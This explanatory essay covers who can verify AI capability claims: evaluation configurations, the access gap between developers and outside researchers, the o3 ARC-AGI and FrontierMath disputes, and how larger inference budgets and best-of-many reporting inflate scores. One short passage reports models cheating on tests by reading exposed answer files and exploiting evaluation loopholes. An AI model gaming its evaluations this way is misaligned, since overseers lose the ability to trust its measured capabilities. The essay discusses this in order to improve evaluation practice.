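# Who can establish what an AI model can do: AI developers, outside researchers and unequal access

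## What has to be specified before anyone can say what a model can do?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. These companies, called developers, usually publish test results with each new model, such as the share of math problems it solved, software bugs it fixed and exam questions it answered correctly. Customers read these results when choosing a product. Governments and the developers' own safety staff read them too, because a model that can find security holes may do so for anyone who pays to use it.

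Most people who want to check a developer's results do not work for the developer. These outside researchers normally pay to use the released model over the internet, while the developer also has unreleased versions, versions with extra training or without safeguards, private software, and as much computing power as it chooses to use. Outside researchers therefore often cannot reproduce a result that a developer announces. When they get a lower score, the developer may have overstated what the model can do, or the researchers may have had weaker tools.

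Capabilities are usually measured with a benchmark, which the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe as a set of queries and a rule for turning the answers into a score. Organisers differ in how much of a benchmark they publish. GAIA, a benchmark of 466 tasks for general assistants, has public answers for one part, while the model-sharing company Hugging Face withholds the answers to the rest. With a semi-private set, the organiser publishes neither questions nor answers, but has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial model, because the model runs nowhere else. The set's secrecy therefore depends partly on the developer handling the questions properly. OpenAI's o3 got its well-known score on the ARC-AGI puzzles on a semi-private set.

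### The five parts of a configuration

A score applies to a configuration, meaning everything the tester fixes before the test begins. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 folders, each holding a household's payslips, bank statements and receipts, and the model succeeds on a folder if it works out the household's income tax correctly to the penny.

A **checkpoint** is one saved version of a model. Developers save many, and one product name may cover several over time, so a household that tries the same product in March and again in June may get two different checkpoints, one of them trained on newer tax rules. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute two checkpoints of a model called Mythos Preview. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the newer one, which was the first model to get through both of the institute's simulated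 computer networks from start to finish. Anyone who cites a result for Mythos Preview has to say which checkpoint produced it.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, for instance on ten thousand completed tax returns. This would probably raise the score on the 100 folders. A reader would want to know whether the product on sale had the same training. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so this part of the configuration matters more than it used to.

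**Safeguards** are trained refusals and filters. If the developer has trained the model to respond to personal tax questions by suggesting an accountant, the model scores zero on every folder where it does so, however easy the arithmetic.

The **harness** (or scaffold) is the software around the model. Here it opens the scanned documents, supplies a calculator, keeps notes when the folder is too long to take in at once, and picks the final figure out of the reply. Even that last step can move a score: *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 guide to evaluation, warns that different extraction rules can give different marks to identical text, as might happen with "1,240" and "1240.00". The larger effects come from how the harness organises the work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses each, and the choice of harness moved the accuracy of Anthropic's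 Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. (The gap was 14 points when he counted runs broken off by a software defect as wrong, and the simplest harness had a somewhat different set of tools, so not all of it is down to design.)

The **inference budget** is the computation or money that the tester spends on running the model, as opposed to training it. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Rechecking every total for an hour, doing this ten times and submitting the most frequent answer uses far more tokens than one quick pass through a folder, and will often do better. A limit that is too tight can cut off a sound reply before it reaches the final figure.

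*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asks for most of this in any published result, along with the statistical uncertainty. Most published papers fall far short. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to read papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of the nearly 4,800 papers whose full text they could obtain, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among papers on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether this mode was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities, reported without the settings, is really a claim about a testing configuration, and readers of most of these papers cannot tell which configuration was used.

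### What a paying customer can set

Someone using a chat website controls little beyond the wording of the prompt, as Harding and Sharadin point out. A customer who connects their own software to the model through an API can also choose among the released models and build almost any harness. They also largely control the budget, meaning how long the model reasons and how many attempts it gets, up to the developer's caps and what they can afford.

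Fixing the checkpoint is harder than it sounds. Starace tied his tests to dated versions where a model's plain name might later point to something else, but Google's preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro came with no dated version to tie them to. Fine-tuning is at best a restricted service, on some models and under the developer's rules. Safeguards normally stay on, unless the developer admits the customer to a special programme. The developer may also add hidden instructions and content filters that a customer never sees. Unreleased checkpoints stay out of reach altogether. (Models whose parameters the developer publishes for download are the exception: outsiders can retrain these and strip their safeguards at will.)

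Testers do not always use the settings available to customers. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games in the official harness and 38.3% with two API options turned on. One option preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarises a long history where the official harness would drop the oldest part. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but any API customer could have run the same comparison on those games.

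### The developer's set and the outsiders' set

"This model can do tax returns" is a claim about a set of configurations, not just one. Harding and Sharadin take the field's working assumption to be that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. If *s(c)* is the score of configuration *c*, then saying that a model can reach a score *t* means that the best *s(c)*, over some set of configurations, is at least *t*.

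Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They treat prompts, filters and harness as background conditions, whereas fine-tuning would produce a different model. But a regulator worried about what a developer could do with a week of extra training will want claims about the model to cover its fine-tuned versions too. Harding and Sharadin regard where to draw the boundary as largely a matter of convention, which seems right, so anyone making a claim about what a model can do has to state the convention.

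Call the configurations that the developer has tried *L*, and those that outside researchers have tried *O*. If everything in *O* is also in *L*, then

$$\max_{c \in O} s(c) \;\le\; \max_{c \in L} s(c),$$

so the best outside score is a lower bound on the best score the developer can reach. Some invented scores on the 100 tax folders show how this works.

| Configuration | Folders correct | In *L* | In *O* |
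|---|---|---|---|
| A: product on sale, simple harness, small budget | 41 | yes | yes |
| B: product on sale, better harness, small budget | 58 | yes | yes |
| C: product on sale, better harness, very large budget | 66 | yes | no |
| D: unreleased checkpoint, fine-tuned on tax returns, no refusals, very large budget | 83 | yes | no |
| E: product on sale, an outsider's own harness, small budget | 88 | no | yes |

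If we exclude row E for now, the outsiders' best score is 58 and the developer's is 83. An outsider who knows only the 58 can conclude that the developer can reach at least 58, but not whether it can score higher or by how much.

The bound fails in row E, where an outside accountant, say, writes a harness that sorts each folder by type of income and has a separate pass check the deductions, which nobody at the developer thought of trying. *O* then does not lie inside *L*, and the best outside score exceeds the best in-house score. This is quite possible in practice, because customers have more freedom over the harness than over any other part of the configuration, and many thousands of them are building one. The harness is also the easiest part to copy. If the accountant publishes it, the developer can run it the next day. The developer can also run it on row D's unreleased checkpoint, which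 the accountant cannot access, and that combination might beat everything in the table.

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

One successful configuration is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it can't requires testing every configuration. If the test was sound, a score of 58 means that the model can do at least that well, while the 42 failures show only that configuration B did not manage those folders. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and evaluators can rarely be sure they have finished it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore present their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

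Some failures are better evidence of a limit than others. If the harness cut off half the instructions, or the model declined to give tax advice, the failure doesn't show whether the model can do tax work. If the model confuses gross with net income in folder after folder, in several harnesses and with plenty of budget left, that is real evidence of a limit. A failure is also stronger evidence if the score had stopped rising before the budget ran out. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from one million tokens to ten million on 12 research-level problems from the benchmark FrontierMath, scores rose by nearly 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, going from 16,000 tokens to ten million added 0.3 points. A failure at the usual budget is therefore weak evidence of a limit on FrontierMath and somewhat stronger evidence on HealthBench, although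 the model might still have done better there in another harness.

A success can also mislead, because the model may have seen the test answers in training. Harding and Sharadin recount that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. They therefore add a condition to the usual analysis, that a success counts only if the output is best explained by the model's being directed at the task. They suggest checking this by altering the question. The tax bill should change if the salary on the payslip changes, but not if the pages are shuffled. An outsider can run this check on any model they can query, but only the developer can search private training data for the test folders themselves.

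A model may also score well by cheating. If the harness leaves the answer file where the model can open it, a perfect score may reflect only that the model read the answers. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Selective reporting can also mislead, even when every run is honest. Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations that all have a true success rate of 60%. On 100 folders, chance typically moves each score by about 5 points in either direction, so if the runs err independently, the best of the 20 will score around 69%. Publishing only that score overstates the success rate by about nine points. The remedy is to rerun the best configuration on new folders. The overstatement tends to grow with the number of configurations tried, and the developer can usually try more than anyone else.

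A single impressive output has the same weakness. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that emits random tokens. Given enough tries, it will produce any correct answer, but nobody would say it has the ability to solve the problem. How much reliability to require depends on the task. A tax program that is right one time in fifty is useless, but one success in fifty at designing a toxin would be alarming.

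### Reproducing, verifying and checking

People who say that outsiders have "confirmed" a developer's result may mean any of three things.

Reproduction means an outside researcher runs the same test on the same configuration and gets the same result, apart from chance variation. This is possible only for configurations outsiders can set up themselves. They can set up A and B in the table, and C if they have the money, but not D.

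Verification means that an outside party confirms a result it could not have produced without the developer's help. The tax office might bring 100 fresh folders to the developer's premises, watch configuration D work through them, and count 83 correct bills. This deals with memorised answers and with a lucky pick among many runs, but the tax office still relies on the developer for what it knows about the checkpoint, the extra training and the harness. If someone else later gets 60 with what they believe is the same configuration, neither side can easily show whose test was at fault. This is a form of what sociologists of science call the experimenter's regress.

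Checking an output requires no access to the model. For example, an accountant can establish that a finished tax return is correct without knowing who or what prepared it. But the accountant doesn't learn how many wrong returns the developer discarded first, what the correct one cost to produce, or whether an employee corrected the deductions.

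## Could outsiders reproduce o3's results on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath?

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that customers could not use until April 2025. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which its earlier GPT-4o scored 5%. It also reported that o3 solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems on which other models scored below 2%. An outside organisation, ARC Prize, ran the puzzle test, while the maths score came from OpenAI alone. When o3 went on sale, testers got much lower scores on both.

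### The December test on ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has its own rule, and that solving them takes only what children know by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

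The main record of the o3 test is ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, tested o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles and 400 public ones, using two levels of compute "at OpenAI's direction". At the lower level, o3 produced 6 samples (complete runs) per puzzle and scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. At the higher level, it produced 1,024 samples per puzzle, used about 172 times as much compute and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize does not explain how 1,024 samples became one submitted answer, and could only speculate about how the model worked internally.

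ARC Prize verified o3's ARC-AGI scores. It held the puzzles and marked the answers, while OpenAI supplied the model and decided how much computation it would get. ARC Prize published the prompt and o3's attempts from the high-compute run so that readers could check the work on public puzzles. It also asked for help with the roughly 9% of those puzzles that o3 failed even though people find them straightforward.

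o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5% on the public puzzles, about 7 and 4 points higher than on the semi-private ones. The gap is only weak evidence that o3 had been exposed to the public answers online, because chance alone typically moves a score on 100 puzzles by three or four points, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

### What 172 times the compute bought

The larger run gained 11.8 percentage points. Spread over the increase in compute, this comes to

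$$\frac{87.5-75.7}{\log_{10}172} \approx \frac{11.8}{2.24} \approx 5.3$$

points for each tenfold increase. This is only an average between two measurements, and the gains have to shrink at some point because no score can exceed 100%. The same result looks better from the other end, since the share of puzzles that o3 failed fell by almost half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

The larger run looks much worse when measured in money. ARC Prize now puts the smaller run at about $26 a puzzle and the larger at $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle it had paid people. The extra 11.8 points therefore cost about $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

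These prices are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the model that ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize knew how many tokens each run had used and multiplied them by the price of another OpenAI model. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive older model, pending an official price for o3. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, a version of o3 released since then. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), an online analysis written between the two revisions, still puts the 75.7% run at $200 a puzzle, which implies a price of about $600 per million tokens. The table applies both prices to the same token counts.

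| Price list used | Per million tokens | 75.7% run, all 100 puzzles | 75.7% run, per puzzle | 87.5% run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro (from March 2025) | about $600 | about $20,100 | about $200 | about $34,200 |
| o3-pro (from December 2025) | $80 | $2,680 | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize limited its public leaderboard to runs costing under $10,000 and had given the 75.7% run first place. At o1-pro's price, that run cost twice the limit; at o3-pro's price, it is well under it again. ARC Prize seems to have missed one line of its table in the second price revision. That line lists $66,772 for the 111 million tokens of the smaller run on the public puzzles, which is the o1-pro rate. At o3-pro's $80 per million, the bill would be about $8,900. Comparisons of o3 with later models should probably start with token counts and consider dollar costs second.

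### Practising on the puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of its 400 puzzles. The rules allowed this, because ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles so that solvers can learn the format and the basic concepts. But OpenAI gave no further details. It might have shown the model each puzzle once among billions of other documents, or it might have generated thousands of variations on each puzzle and trained the model on those.

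The obvious way to find out how much training on ARC puzzles mattered would have been to test an otherwise identical o3 that had never trained on them, which only OpenAI could have supplied. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it had not yet tested such a model, and its later report on o3 does not include that test.

Practice on the training puzzles probably does not fully explain o3's score. Each semi-private puzzle has its own rule, so o3 could not have solved them by reciting the training puzzles. Any large model trained on the web could also have had the public puzzles in its training data, yet GPT-4o scored only 5%. However, ARC Prize reported that a large combination of entries from its public competition, which were built for these puzzles and used little compute, scored 81% on the private set. Specialised practice can evidently produce a high score on ARC-AGI-1 without much general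 ability, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it contributed to o3's score.

### The o3 that customers could buy

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize published its results six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Customers could set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On the same semi-private set, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that ARC Prize had launched in March, it scored 1.9% and 2.9%. In December ARC Prize had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on that set even with high compute. The scores were far lower than that, though they came from a different model using less computation.

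Relying mostly on what OpenAI told it, ARC Prize lists five differences between the released o3 and the version tested in December, which it now calls o3-preview. The released o3 was a different model. It could take images as well as text. OpenAI did not offer customers the amount of computation that the preview had used. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some from the web. OpenAI had also fine-tuned it for chat and other products, which gave it different strengths and weaknesses.

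(On the training data, the wording shifted. In April ARC Prize described the preview as trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", where in December it had specified the public training set. Taken literally, the April wording could take in some of the 400 public evaluation puzzles as well. It is probably just looser phrasing, but an outsider has no way to check.)

The checkpoint, the fine-tuning and the inference budget had all changed at once, so the two scores can't show how much each change contributed to the 23-point drop from 75.7% to 53%. An outsider could have narrowed the difference in budget by running the released o3 six times on every puzzle and submitting the most frequent answers. Separating the effects of the checkpoint and the fine-tuning would require access to the preview model.

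The released model at high effort would have been the nearest thing to a fair comparison. It returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and failed to respond or ran out of time on the rest. Of the 37, it got 82% right, or about 30 puzzles. If it would have failed all 63 missing puzzles, its full score would be 30%, and if it would have solved them all, 93%:

$$\frac{30}{100} = 30\% \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{30+63}{100} = 93\%.$$

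This range includes the medium-effort score and both of the preview's scores, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out that the released o3 at high effort was as good as the preview at its most expensive setting.

The pattern of the missing answers makes that unlikely. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often right than later ones, and that models running on less compute had tended to fail the puzzles o3 left unanswered. It therefore regards the 82% as an upper bound. To reach 75.7% overall, the released o3 would have had to solve about 72% of the missing puzzles. To reach 87.5%, it would have had to solve about 91% of them, compared with 82% of the apparently easier ones it answered. Results for a smaller model, o4-mini, illustrate how much partial results can overstate performance. At high effort, it answered only 11 of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and got two of those right, or 18%.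 At medium effort, it scored 2.3% on the full set.

The April test is much easier to repeat than the December one. ARC Prize published its harness and the responses to public puzzles, and anyone with an API account could run the same model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* argued that readers should treat results from unpublished models with caution. That seems fair, although the April test used a different configuration, so its results don't show that the December ones were wrong.

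### FrontierMath: 25% or 10%?

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the answer is a number or another exact object that a program can check. Nearly all the problems are private. ARC Prize had at least marked o3's puzzle answers itself, but the only public evidence for o3's FrontierMath result was OpenAI's announcement.

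In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath with aggressive use of computation at test time (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own results for the released o3, which scored around 10%. Another new OpenAI model did best in the same round, with 15% to 19% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), so no model on sale had reached the December figure in Epoch's tests.

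BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matches what Epoch later measured. OpenAI can therefore say it never hid the weaker result. Most people remember the 25%, though, and OpenAI did not explain what produced the difference in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

In explanations quoted by BusinessGhana, Epoch said that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, used more computation, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's November 2024 set had 180 problems, and Epoch's February 2025 set had 290.

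The change in problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the earlier 180 problems, the released o3 would have scored about 16% on OpenAI's set, which leaves nine points of the gap unexplained. This assumes that the later set contains all or nearly all of the earlier problems.

More computation is a more plausible explanation. McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models, but their gains on FrontierMath from a larger budget suggest that the effect can be this large. Epoch AI now stops a model after one million tokens per problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On the ARC puzzles, which are much easier than research mathematics, o3-preview at high compute used about 57 million tokens per puzzle across all its samples.

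OpenAI had also changed the model between the demonstration and the release. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released o3 to be cheaper and more useful in general, so its scores might differ from those in the demonstration.

### The same gap for o3-mini

OpenAI and Epoch also reported different results for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that went on sale before o3. OpenAI announced that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a tool for running Python code, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, while Epoch got 11%.

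| Model | OpenAI's higher figure | OpenAI's lower figure | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | over 25% | about 10% | about 10% |
| o3-mini, high effort | over 32% | 10% or less | 11% |

The lower figure for o3-mini comes from a comment by Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay that an employee of the European AI Office wrote in a private capacity. Glazer noted that each announcement contained two scores, one at or below 10% and one at or above 25%. Epoch didn't know what produced the higher scores, but he suggested some mixture of extreme computation, tools, a better harness and voting among many answers. He was fairly sure that no publicly accessible method would get the model to perform that well.

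The results also differ in how much scores fell as the problems got harder. Epoch sorts the problems into tiers of difficulty, and in its tests o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the first tier than on the second and third. In OpenAI's test the model solved over 28% of the third tier, not far below its overall score. Extra computation might well help most on hard problems, where a first attempt usually goes wrong, but Epoch couldn't test this without OpenAI's harness and settings.

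Unlike most outsiders, Glazer could read the model's reasoning, because Epoch had a copy of the record from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini. The reasoning was extremely long, and Glazer found that the model questioned its own steps, corrected its errors and backtracked until it reached an answer it expressed confidence in. This check of the output gives some support to OpenAI's score, because a model that had simply memorised the answers would have had little need to work this way.

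The essay shows how little an outsider can conclude from a failure. Its author, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had tried o3-mini in the ordinary chat window on problems from a Hungarian school competition. He judged it about as good as the country's best 14-year-old and far from an Olympiad medal, which he found hard to reconcile with a score of 32% on FrontierMath. He thought the main reason for the gap was that FrontierMath requires only a final answer, not a proof. But he conceded that OpenAI might be getting much more out of the model than he could, and after Glazer's comment he added a note that the longer reasoning helped more than he had expected.

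### Who held the answers

A month after the announcement, OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised a different problem for the FrontierMath score. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems for which it gets only the statements. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

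Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 presentation. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions until people complained. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch admits that its contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so systematically.

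*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the problems for training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether the company had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when his article appeared, but Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

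Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and two facts make it less likely. First, the problem set that OpenAI used is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the announcement, which left little time for training (though OpenAI may have had earlier batches). Second, o3's score depended heavily on how much computation it used, and OpenAI's own lower figure was about 10%. A model that had memorised the solutions should have been able to recall them with little computation.

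A developer that has the problems and solutions can also benefit without training on them. It can test every new version of its model on the problems and keep the versions that do well, which its competitors can't do. A verbal promise not to train on the problems wouldn't cover this, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had done either one.

The 50-problem holdout was supposed to settle such doubts, but Epoch AI was still finalising it when it published the clarification, after the o3 announcement. Fifty problems would have been enough for a rough check. A model with a true rate of 25% would typically score within about six points of that, so the test could usually distinguish 25% from 10%, but not from 20%. The check would have required the December o3, with the December harness and budget, and customers never got access to that configuration. Glazer said in January 2025 that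 he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. Epoch then evaluated the released model rather than the December version.

Outside researchers other than Epoch AI are in a still weaker position, because they lack both the model and the test. Epoch has published just twelve of the problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the rest. The test also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch addressed in a June 2026 revision by correcting 135 problems and dropping 12. All the scores from 2024 and 2025 refer to the uncorrected version. The errors make it harder to say how much mathematics a score of 10% or 25% represented, but they don't explain why OpenAI and Epoch disagreed, since both used the uncorrected version. The errors may have lasted so long because so few people could see the problems.

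### When other models reached 87.5%

Models that customers could use caught up with o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 after about a year. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, roughly o3-preview's lower score, at 49 cents a puzzle, according to the *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*. A preview of the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think matched o3-preview's higher score of 87.5%, but its cost could only be guessed.

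OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 Pro seems to have been the first model on general sale to pass 87.5%, scoring 90.5% in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's claim that the model did so at roughly 390 times lower cost than o3-preview, or about $12 a puzzle instead of $4,560. But the ratio depends on the price assigned to o3-preview, which was never for sale. At the o1-pro price that ARC Prize had been using until that month, the cost would have fallen nearly 3,000-fold.

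Later models have scored far higher than o3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 31.0% for GPT-5.1 and 40.3% for GPT-5.2, both above the 25% claimed for o3. OpenAI again reported these FrontierMath scores itself, and it owns most of the problems.

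A later model that gets the same score hasn't reproduced the earlier result, because it is a different model with different training. It makes the earlier claim easier to believe, since the technology could evidently achieve that score a year later. But the later models may have had more help from ARC material than o3-preview did. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it the puzzles as bare grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. They conclude that its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material. They can't measure how much this raises scores, or tell whether developers include the material on purpose.

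## What does a larger inference budget buy?

The larger of o3-preview's two runs on ARC-AGI-1 used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one and scored about 12 points higher. A tester who can afford that much computation can make more attempts at each problem, let each attempt run longer, or test many versions of a model and publish the best score. With more or longer attempts, the model can solve problems it would otherwise have missed. Picking the best of many scores can raise the published number even if the model hasn't improved.

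### More attempts at each problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, six attempts (the number in o3-preview's smaller run) have about an 11% chance of including a correct answer. With the 1,024 attempts of the larger run, the chance that none is correct is about one in a billion. A tester with the budget for only six attempts will usually report that the model can't solve the problem, while one with the budget for 1,024 will report that it can.

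| Attempts | At least one success if *p* = 2% | At least one success if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 48% | 3% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 64% |

The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is correct, but someone still has to identify a correct one. This is easy for software that has to pass a set of tests, because the tester can run all 1,024 versions and keep one that passes. But a household with 1,024 calculations of its income tax can't tell which is right without working through the return itself.

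A common substitute is majority voting, which means submitting the most frequent answer. Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose the model gets the household's tax bill right in 40% of attempts, and no wrong figure comes up more than 10% of the time. A single attempt is then usually wrong, but a vote over 1,024 attempts is almost certain to be right. Now suppose the model gets the bill right in only 2% of attempts, while in 15% it omits the same allowance and gets the same wrong figure. Of 1,024 attempts, about 20 give the correct bill and about 154 give that wrong one, so the correct bill has almost no chance of winning the vote, and adding more attempts lowers that chance further.

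Some published results avoid having to select the correct attempt by using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts matches the answer key. This is a reasonable measure of what a model can occasionally produce, but a customer has no answer key and may get much less from the same attempts.

### Longer attempts at unsolved problems

Mathematical proofs are a good test of what a larger budget buys, because a computer can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, selected them from the 652 still open. He chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A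 model gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends when the model produces a proof or disproof that passes the check, has spent $300, or has worked for 72 hours.

Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of the 68, one at a cost of $218 and the other at $247. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none.

Astra's real limit was higher than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom leave it out of the score because it went over the limit. The mistake nearly doubled the budget, and Astra produced three solutions where $300 would have produced two.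 The comparison isn't exact, because the spending meter available to Astra showed only about half of what it had used, and it might have worked differently with a correct one.

Epoch AI also ran many attempts with larger budgets and variations in the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem in Bloom's catalogue | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
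|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1931) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Both the length and the number of attempts mattered. The one successful attempt at problem 571 took 41 hours and would have failed under a $300 limit. Only one attempt in three succeeded on each of problems 548 and 571, so a tester with money for a single long attempt would probably have missed them.

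Most of the money, however, went on attempts that failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them were on 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. About three attempts per conjecture are too few to show that Astra can't solve these conjectures. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

Writing the proof in Lean also uses some of the budget. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite. A tester with mathematicians to read ordinary proofs can spend the whole budget on the mathematics.

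By 29 October 2026, the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. To judge how much of that success was due to spending, outsiders would need to know how much OpenAI spent and how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out both figures.

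### Testing many versions and publishing the best

As in the earlier example of the tax folders, a developer that tests 20 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score will overstate what the model can do. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. On a benchmark where each score has a standard error of 3 points, the published score would be too high by about

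$$1.87 \times 3 \approx 5.6 \text{ points}.$$

The excess would be about 4.6 points with 10 versions and about 6.7 with 50, so the first few versions bring most of the benefit. A competitor with an equally good model and a single try would beat the published score one time in 21.

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models, let developers test in this way. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one language model beats another depends on the gap between their scores. On Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time, and one 11 points ahead wins about 52%.

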